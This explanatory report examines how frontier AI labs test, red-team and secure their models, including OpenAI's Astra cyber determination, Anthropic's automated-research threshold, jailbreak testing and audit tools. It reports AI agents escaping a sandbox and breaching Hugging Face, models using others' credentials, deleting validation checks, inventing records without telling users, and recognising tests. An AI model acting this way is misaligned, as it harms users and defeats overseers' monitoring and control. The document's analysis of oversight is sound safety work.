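# Internal security, capability assessment and red-teaming at frontier AI labs, and whether they keep pace with model capability

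## What do frontier labs check, and when?

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff test whether a new model can do dangerous things, attack it to find out how it fails, and guard both the model and the computers it runs on. These checks began as voluntary practice. Companies started to publish written policies about them in September 2023, and sixteen agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By the end of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Models improved quickly over the same years. Whether the checks improved as fast is disputed, and the answer depends a good deal on which check is being considered.

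### Three processes with different jobs

Capability assessment means testing whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice build a biological weapon or attack computer networks on its own. To see the model's full ability, testers often use a version that the lab has not trained to refuse. OpenAI said in its survey answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it had assessed GPT-5.5 in this "helpful-only" form.

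Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model or system to find failures before others do. Red-teamers usually target a version with safeguards and try to get past them. Safeguards are measures that stop a capable model from causing harm, such as refusal training, filters and limits on who gets access. While a capability assessment judges a model's level of ability, red-teaming produces a list of failures, and a short list may only mean that the attackers ran out of time.

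Internal security covers two problems that need different controls. The first is theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, since a rival or a criminal who copies them has the model. Against this, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, logging and a rule that several people must approve access. The second problem, which became the pressing one in 2026, is that the model can now write and run code for hours and may act outside its task. Labs therefore run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions away from real systems. The nine common elements that METR found in company policies include a heading for the security of weights but none for containing a model's own actions.

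A safety framework connects internal security, capability assessment and red-teaming. It is a lab's published policy linking tests, protections and decisions to capability thresholds (levels of ability, set in advance, at which the lab says it will require stronger protections). Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison contain such thresholds. Much of the framework depends on capability assessment, because if testers underrate a model, the stronger safeguards never take effect and nobody has a reason to red-team them.

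### One model's life at OpenAI

OpenAI is a useful example because it has published an account of each stage of a model's life, and one of its models, Astra, went through much of the process in public view. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI introduced several of the controls described in the post after its agents escaped a sandbox in July 2026 and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

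Checks start during training, which includes reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks with an automatic reward and improves by trial and error, often using tools that run code. OpenAI now runs this training in sandboxes without live internet access and tests the sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models attack them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or a piece of one) as it works and pass doubtful cases to automated investigators. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI said the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running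 the monitored model.

Capability assessment also begins before training and development are over, because a test run only at the end would come too late for safeguards needed during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level. For a model at the higher "Critical" level, it also requires them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and eleven days later a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still on hold until they could run in a more secure environment.

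Then employees start using the model for practical work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post, staff at this stage can give a model access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI now relies less on the sandbox and more on alignment (the model's disposition to act as its developers intend), limits built into the surrounding systems, and live monitoring. Outside testers may not have finished by this point. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external safety tests ended after broad internal deployment.

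Before release, testing becomes more systematic. OpenAI starts with automated evaluations, which it uses as proxies for dangerous abilities that nobody can test directly. Some of these can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. When they cannot, the company turns to slower methods: red-teaming by human experts, consultations, and expensive tests by outside organisations. For GPT-5.5, the outside testers included two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Among the private testers, SecureBio examined biological capabilities, Irregular examined cyber capabilities, and Gray Swan and FAR.AI attacked the safeguards. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes more than 100 outside red-teamers who came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages between them, and had access to versions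 of GPT-4o, an earlier model, for several months before its launch.

After the extra evaluations, OpenAI went from suspecting to concluding that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, describes it as the company's first model at that level. OpenAI judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

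OpenAI explains more clearly who decides whether to deploy a model than who tests it. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews both and recommends whether to deploy. Senior leadership then decides, with oversight from a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In its survey answers, OpenAI lists "Preparedness" and "Dangerous capability evaluations" among the sub-teams and projects under Johannes Heidecke, who leads Safety Systems, and Mia Glaese, who leads Alignment, but does not say which of them is responsible for each.

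At release, OpenAI publishes a system card, the document in which a lab reports the tests it ran on a model. The checks then shift to what users do. Classifiers and human reviewers look for misuse, investigators follow up, and an incident plan sets out how to judge a problem's severity and whom to tell. At least every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update its formal risk report on its most capable models. OpenAI says it keeps checking because better prompting and tools can draw more out of a model after launch, so it treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what the model can do.

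Anthropic's transparency page, updated in July 2026, describes a Safeguards team that works with outside experts to test models against the company's usage policy. It also describes rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months. These cover its AI systems as a group, so it can publish them without waiting for a launch.

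### What keeping pace could mean

In both August and November, OpenAI wrote that its ability to understand, align and secure its models "must stay ahead" of their capabilities. This standard is hard to assess as a single claim, because a check can fall behind in at least three ways.

The first is throughput, where a check is too slow or scarce for the volume of work. METR did not directly evaluate GPT-5.5, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that this was partly because METR lacked the capacity.

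Labs can miss risks when their checks don't cover the activity where those risks arise. Before the changes of summer 2026, OpenAI monitored its internal deployments and frontier RL training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the model that escaped in July was not monitored at all.

Validity is the hardest of the three to observe from outside. A check is invalid when its result does not predict what the model will really do, for example because the model recognises the test and behaves better than it otherwise would. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September guidelines advise developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels at which the result blocks further progress.

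Problems with throughput, coverage and validity need different remedies. More staff and computing power help with throughput and, to a degree, with coverage. They do little for validity, because repeating a misleading test gives the same misleading answer. Success on one count can also hide failure on another. When a model in training reached the live internet in September, OpenAI's system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That quick response doesn't show what happened in runs the system was not watching, or whether there was problematic behaviour that the detectors did not recognise.

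### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what outsiders know about these checks, including nearly all of the life cycle above, comes from the labs' own documents. These documents are detailed, and some are now published to meet legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework in May to show how its practices fit California's AI transparency law and the EU's code of practice. But the companies choose what to include. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release, and that the model's public summary had not mentioned them. A framework is even weaker evidence, because it describes what staff should do without showing whether they did it.

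Incident reports are closer to practice because they show a check working or failing on a particular day. An admission that damages the company, such as OpenAI's about the gaps in its monitoring, also deserves more trust than a claim of success. But reports exist only for failures that somebody noticed, and there are too few to estimate a failure rate.

External evaluators have less reason to flatter a model, but they depend on the lab for access, time and often permission to publish. OpenAI requires evaluators to get its approval before they disclose results from pre-release testing. When asked about its testers' independence, it said it had no financial ties to METR and the two government institutes, but did not say this about any other tester. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers and says the payment never depends on their conclusions. External evaluators therefore differ considerably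 in how independent they are, though this doesn't make their findings wrong.

Press reports can reveal what no company would publish, but they often rely on unnamed staff, whose position and motives a reader cannot weigh. The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team, which is associated with its capability assessments, shows how little an outsider may be able to settle. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained, according to an update that Constantin (2026) added to *OpenAI preparedness team* a day after it first appeared. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as disbanding a team, but it concerns who was checking OpenAI's models only weeks before the company classed Astra as Critical.

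Company surveys make gaps easier to see because every lab gets the same questions. The most useful recent one is in the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, sent its questions to nine companies on 20 April 2026 and collected evidence until 3 June. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, replied. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The survey has 34 questions, mostly multiple choice: sixteen on whistleblowing, six on external testing before release, three on internal deployment and nine on safety practices and teams. Seven outside experts used the answers and public documents to grade the companies, and no company scored above a C+.

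The answers matter more here than the grades, but companies could skip any question, and the institute cannot verify what they wrote. It says it has to assume official reports are truthful. It also could not assess what labs spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it, so the survey has the least information on internal security. The form's list of current flagship models was out of date. It named GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while OpenAI answered about GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind about Gemini 3.1 Pro. The institute stopped collecting evidence before the Hugging Face breach in July, so OpenAI's answers describe checks that the company has since substantially rebuilt.

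## How does a lab decide that a model is dangerously capable?

Testers start with a harm that people fear, such as a model helping someone start an epidemic. They cannot test for this directly, so they score the model on safer tasks that stand in for it. The result is only as reliable as the match between those tasks and the real harm.

### From a feared harm to a verdict

Staff begin with a threat model, which sets out who might cause the harm, by what route, and what stops them today. OpenAI's governance framework covers severe harms, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Some of these harms are hard to study. OpenAI says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It is still working out how to assess manipulation, which it thinks it may handle better by monitoring models after release.

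Labs use the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model counts as dangerous. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI's High level covers a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background, and "counterfactual" means that the help must go beyond what that person could have got from tools available in 2021, such as search engines.

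Testers then choose tasks to stand in for the harm. They might ask a model to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, or let it attack a simulated network. OpenAI sets in advance the scores at which it will suspect that a model has reached a threshold.

How hard the testers try matters as much as the tasks. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools or extra training, and too little of it makes a model look less capable than it is. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's earlier method included using 1% of computing power for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both with a general requirement to match the effort that likely attackers would make, because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should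 be. It also extended the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, because teams had been so busy running tests that they had too little time to improve them.

People then judge what the scores mean. OpenAI describes its conclusion as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and has no formula that converts scores into a level. At Anthropic, subject experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it before it goes up for approval. Careful groups can disagree about much the same evidence, as Anthropic and METR did over the models of July 2026.

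### Ruling a capability out, and failing to find it

Skilled testers can rule out a dangerous capability for the time being if every route to the harm includes a step that the model can't do, even in an easier version and with good tools and plenty of attempts. If the testers had just two days and a basic set-up, or if the model recognised the test and held back, the score may be equally low, but it shows only that they didn't find the capability.

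High scores are ambiguous too. OpenAI notes that a model can pass its tests without having reached the threshold. A model may do well in a simulated network and still fail against a real, defended one. This leaves a wide range of results that neither rule out a dangerous ability nor demonstrate one. Stronger models tend to fall in this range because they saturate the easy tests, meaning they score too high for those tests to rule anything out.

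A lab therefore needs a rule about where the burden of proof lies. OpenAI says it has, as a precaution, treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In October 2024, Anthropic similarly stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. These rules rightly require a lab to show that a model is not over a threshold, but they also leave more to the judgement of whoever decides how much evidence is enough.

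Testing people as well as models is one way to reduce the number of results that leave a lab unsure whether a model is dangerously capable. Hong and colleagues did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. Both attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. The main outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) managed to do.

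There were so few successes in either group that the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect, so it does not prove that the models were harmless. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest handicap) to 2.62 (a large advantage). The trial therefore did not find a large effect on the most important outcome, but AI may have had a smaller effect on the steps towards it.

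The trial also shows how long it takes to gather good evidence. The novices worked with the models available from June to August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. That same month, Anthropic published a risk report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. A trial like this is a far better guide to what people can do with a model than exam questions are, but a lab that wants to release a model this month cannot wait for one. The trial can help the lab check whether its quick tests predict what people can do, but the lab still has to guess how far the result applies to a stronger model.

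### Thresholds and decision rights at three labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all link protections to capability thresholds, but they track different sets of abilities. In the table, OpenAI's entry on AI research follows its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. Google DeepMind's thresholds follow the wording of version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, though the current version is 3.1.

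| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts develop a highly dangerous new one, or carries out the full process unaided | Helps people with basic training produce known weapons; separately, replaces the scarce experts needed for new ones | Gives actors with low or medium resources enough help to add severe harm |
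| Cyberattacks | High: removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided | No threshold | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm |
| AI research | High: equals a mid-career engineer for every researcher. Critical: automates research fully, or delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Replaces all research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress | Speeds progress well beyond historical rates; separately, automates any AI research team |
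| Who decides | Senior leadership, on advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |
| Who can overrule | The board | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve in one special case | Unclear from outside |

Anthropic's column lists no threshold for cyberattacks, the subject of OpenAI's most important determination of 2026. The policy's fourth threshold instead covers misaligned AI in positions where sabotage could do lasting damage. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepted that cyberattacks alone might not be catastrophic enough to qualify, but still found their exclusion odd.

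Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It sets alert scores below them, which should give warning before a model reaches a threshold. Its framework also has a threshold for harmful manipulation, an area that OpenAI treats as exploratory.

Crossing a threshold has different consequences at each company. OpenAI's Critical level requires safeguards during development. Anthropic now lists its thresholds in a table of recommendations for the whole industry, alongside its own plans. This is looser than the policy's original promise, described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, to pause if adequate protections were not ready.

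OpenAI has drawn the sharpest criticism over who can block a release. Its Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which leadership can overrule. In its summer index, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove this power. The worry is that the executives responsible for revenue and release dates also make the final decision on whether a model is safe to release.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the board can reverse leadership's decision and order a different course. A defender of this arrangement could add that somebody has to be accountable for the decision, and that an advisory group with a veto would in effect make the decision without being responsible for it. But the board can only reverse a decision it hears about in time. OpenAI's governance framework requires staff to write down why they consider a model's risks acceptable, informed by the group's recommendations,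 but it has no rule for publishing a disagreement, so an override could stay inside the company.

Much the same objection applies to Anthropic. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision on a risk report and any resulting plans, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body set up to hold the company to its public mission). The report needs the approval of those two bodies only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers are creating the danger anyway. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. However, Anthropic must show the full report to at least 200 employees, and the Trust can demand an outside review, which makes a bad decision harder to hide but doesn't prevent it.

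The Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without executive leadership's agreement. It asked the company to name an executive risk officer and submit to independent audits.

### Astra and the Critical level

With Astra, OpenAI reported its uncertainty before it reached a conclusion. On 7 August 2026, it said its evidence could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, it concluded that the model had reached that level.

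The step took more work because the definition requires a model to succeed against many critical real-world systems, or to attack hardened targets in new ways when given only a general goal. A lab can't test this on a working power grid, so it has to argue from replicas, software it may lawfully test and expert opinion. Even a strong result on any of these doesn't establish that the model would succeed against many systems or against real defenders. OpenAI used further evaluations to close most of that gap in the evidence in 25 days.

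OpenAI extended its monitoring at once instead of waiting those 25 days, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company was slowing Astra's release because of the doubt. If OpenAI had required proof first, Astra would have spent most of August under the weaker controls. In that sense the rule worked as intended, and the later verdict justified it.

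The assessment gave a warning before release, but the protections it called for were not ready. Staff were already running jobs on Astra by 7 August, and eleven days later many of those jobs were still waiting for a secure enough place to run. An earlier warning, at a score well below Critical, would have given the security teams time to build the protections.

### Anthropic and automated AI research

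Anthropic had a different problem, because its best tests no longer measured whether AI was doing so much of the company's research that progress might become self-reinforcing. Anthropic would count its threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also count the threshold as met if the pace of AI progress had doubled, or the company expected it to, and automation plausibly explained much of the change.

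Doubling the pace of progress requires more than doubling what each researcher gets done, because twice the effort does not guarantee twice the progress. Suppose that in a normal year a lab trains with three times as much computing power as the year before and uses it three times as efficiently. That year's progress is worth a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the pace, the lab would make two such years of progress in one, worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic measures the pace against both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much.

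Anthropic has changed this definition twice since February 2026. Under the 8 July change, a model does not meet the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but the overall pace of progress stays level because everything else is getting harder. The reasoning is coherent, since the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and a level pace is no sign of that. But the change took effect one week before 15 July, the cutoff date for the August report's coverage of Anthropic's models. thezvi, writing about threshold changes in general, expects labs to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would rather they honoured the original even then, because a commitment is meant to bind labs before they come under pressure.

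By February, models had already saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In its report that month, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher and concluded that the risk was very low. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion and criticised the survey. The sample was small and the respondents were judging their employer's product, but they used the model every day on the work in question, which gave them evidence no benchmark can provide.

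In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 took a shorter route, concluding that the model did not exceed the capabilities of Anthropic's most capable existing model. This saves time and is sound as long as the assessment of the stronger model was sound, but any mistake in that assessment carries over to every comparison that relies on it.

The strongest model covered in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) was an unreleased one that the company called Model 2. According to thezvi, three kinds of evidence had by then replaced the old tests.

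One was CoBench, a new and harder test that Anthropic built from problems its own staff had already solved. A model has to find the root cause of each problem. Anthropic left out the problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could solve reliably, and estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. This was fairly clear evidence that Model 2 could not replace the research staff, which is the first case in the definition. However, the 85% mark is Anthropic's own estimate, and a researcher's job includes deciding which problems are worth working on as well as diagnosing known faults.

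For the second case, the doubling of pace, Anthropic tracked its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. If AI were greatly speeding up research, scores should start rising faster. The Opus models followed the existing trend and the Mythos models came several months ahead of it, but Anthropic did not think that AI research assistance had caused the jump. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above its predecessor, about a month's normal progress, which fits poorly with its large gain on CoBench. thezvi guessed that Anthropic had built the model for internal work and had not given it the general skills that the index measures. If so, the index understated the kind of ability that mattered most for this threshold.

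Anthropic also kept asking its staff for their views. A substantial number of engineers now thought that models might fully replace junior employees within several months, though replacing senior researchers still seemed out of reach.

Anthropic concluded that AI was accelerating its research but had not yet doubled the pace of progress. In a passage that Axios quoted, it wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports", because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured improvements. Its new evidence was more relevant than those tests because it concerned Anthropic's real work, but it was harder for outsiders to check because nobody else had the same problems, unreleased models or staff.

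METR was able to check some of this because Anthropic gave it internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it regards as an early warning. The two judgments are compatible, because Anthropic itself treats a doubling as an early sign of a much larger change, in which effective computing power rises a thousandfold or far more within a year.

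On the same day, METR published its own estimate of the acceleration. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. The threshold is a doubling, which is well inside that range, so deciding whether Anthropic has crossed it takes judgement. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought, from reading the report and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed it.

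The answer also depends on which models are on the chart. According to thezvi, the released models alone could still be read as a steady trend with a single jump at Mythos. That reading no longer fit once the unreleased models were included, and the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders who see only released models would have missed much of the evidence.

METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could share its main conclusions freely. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up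 would show other developers how to go faster. His argument has force, because faster rivals are part of the danger the threshold is meant to catch. But the redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR for much of the reasoning, as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

Five days later Anthropic changed its verdict. In an amendment to its share prospectus on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It did not base this on what it had observed in current models. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements are consistent with the definition, which covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one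 it has observed.

The reversal came less than three months after the August report, and METR's review appeared 16 weeks after the date the report covered. An outside check of that depth is valuable, but this one covered July's models and came out when Anthropic was already releasing newer ones. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses this threshold. But the company reached its new verdict by looking ahead to future models, so it isn't obvious that any current model triggers the requirement.

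## How does red-teaming work, and what can it rule out?

Once a lab has decided that a model needs safeguards, it tests them by asking people, and increasingly other models, to try to break them. Red-teamers find many failures, and labs fix a good number of them. A failed attack is much harder to learn from, because the safeguards may still have a weakness that nobody tried to exploit.

### Experts, government testers and the public

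The most direct method is to have experts in a dangerous field work with the model. They notice faults that an automatic score would miss, such as a plan that reads well but would fail in a laboratory. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2, and thezvi quotes the results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare earths. In each, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging how new its ideas were.

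An exercise like this is close to capability assessment, since it mainly gives the lab evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold. thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the company's second biology threshold, but he wanted to know what result would have changed that conclusion.

Turning expert knowledge into a test that others can repeat makes it last longer. For *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues worked with law enforcement and policy experts to build tests for romance scams, impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. Similarly, when OpenAI's staff identify a new kind of failure, they often write a fixed set of tasks around it and run them on later models to see whether the failure has come back.

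Attacking safeguards takes different skills and works better with inside information. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute attacked the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that look for jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give answers its safeguards should block). Anthropic gave the testers early versions of the filters, internal documents about the defences, the filters' live scores, and models with full, partial and no protection. Comparing these models helps testers tell whether a safeguard stopped them or the model didn't know the answer.

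The testers found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some individually. After one discovery, it redesigned the structure of its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack but left related ones for attackers to try. A redesign like this takes more work than a patch but is worth more.

Bug bounties open the search to many more people by rewarding outsiders who find the kinds of jailbreak a lab worries about. Anthropic's programme has had hundreds of participants. Anthropic says bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle weaknesses. A report is most useful if the lab can use it to block similar attacks too. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists research from November 2024 on using a few examples of a new jailbreak to block the whole class quickly. The researchers started from the view that perfect protection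 is hard to achieve, so a fast response matters too.

A bounty that draws few or no reports is hard to interpret, because the safeguards may be strong or the reward may be too small to attract good attackers. People who try and give up have little reason to file a report, so the lab may not know how much effort its safeguards withstood.

### Models that attack and audit other models

A lab may change its safeguards many times a year, and automated attackers can retest them after each change faster than people can. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. It reasoned that it might one day face state-sponsored attackers with large teams, which a bounty cannot imitate.

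According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It compared its automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. If the result holds up, this is a real gain in throughput, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the outcome. The goal also required only that the system's findings be more substantial in total, so the system could meet it and still miss some attacks that only a person would think of. This is a reason to keep the bounties.

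Attackers who test safeguards pose as malicious users, while an audit looks for bad behaviour by the model itself, including when the user has asked for nothing improper. Anthropic publicly released Petri, its auditing tool, in October 2025. Researchers describe a simulated workplace or product in which a failure would do harm, and an auditing model runs the exchange with the model under test over many turns. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the simulations harder to recognise as tests.

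OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes AI auditors with more freedom. OpenAI gives these agents a lot of computing power to explore how a model might misbehave. The agents can change the task or its surroundings, watch what the model does, and adapt their next attempt. The audits found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that got in their way, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. In some cases, models tried to cross a sandbox boundary to recover lost data.

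When an audit reveals a gap in its tests, OpenAI checks that the finding is real, then builds a fixed test from it. Staff use the test to compare models and to see whether a proposed remedy works. They also check whether their monitoring would have caught the behaviour, so one audit can expose faults in both the model and its safeguards.

Researchers can measure how often auditors miss hidden behaviours by planting some in models and counting the misses. Anthropic's AuditBench, from March 2026, is a set of 56 such models. In another study, Anthropic found that its audits before release could catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, which is an easier case because an overt saboteur makes little effort to hide.

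Researchers disagree about how far such exercises support confidence in a real audit. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would add to the risk. That judgement depends on its audits being good enough to have found such tendencies, and Anthropic was only moderately confident that they were. A post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argues that neither current capability tests nor exercises with planted behaviours strongly support claims of this kind. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 provides some direct evidence for this doubt. METR noted some minor misbehaviour that the company's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more.

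Outside auditors may miss different problems than a lab's own testers do. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models.

### How long do safeguards hold?

The time an expert needs to defeat a safeguard can be more informative than whether the expert succeeds, because good attackers usually succeed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system they had tested, but the effort required varied. The Institute used requests related to biological misuse to compare two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

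This is good evidence that some defences improved a great deal in a short time. But the comparison covers only two systems, in one of the areas that labs defend most heavily, and part of the difference comes from whether a ready-made attack existed. Once somebody publishes the seven-hour attack, others may be able to repeat it in minutes until the lab fixes the weakness. However, the Institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts, and it notes that a model's answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. The seven hours cover only getting a forbidden answer, and producing a weapon would take much longer.

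Progress elsewhere was much weaker. Basic, widely available attacks broke through the safeguards of some recent systems, and testers often found it much easier to get harmful answers on subjects other than biology. The UK AI Security Institute also compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, so ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance). The strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them, so a company's safeguards can keep pace with capability in one area and fall behind in another. The figures cover models released up to October 2025, before the much stronger ones of 2026.

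Occasionally the attackers fail. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that experts had spent more than 3,000 hours red-teaming a prototype of its classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. The government testers did find universal jailbreaks, but they attacked other versions of the classifiers, so the results don't contradict each other. A clean result applies only to the version tested, so a lab that changes the system has to test it again.

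### The arithmetic of a clean result

Batalis (2026) suggests in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that we treat a safety test like any other experiment and ask what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. When a test finds no failures, we can use simple probability to work out fairly exactly which claims the result supports.

If a model fails in a fraction p of runs, each run has a 1 − p chance of passing. If the runs are also independent, the chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n runs without a failure, testers by convention reject any failure rate that would make that result less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot reject is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

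Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore p ≈ 3/n.

| Clean runs, with no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | about 3,000 |
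| 10,000 | about 0.03% | about 300 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | about 1 |

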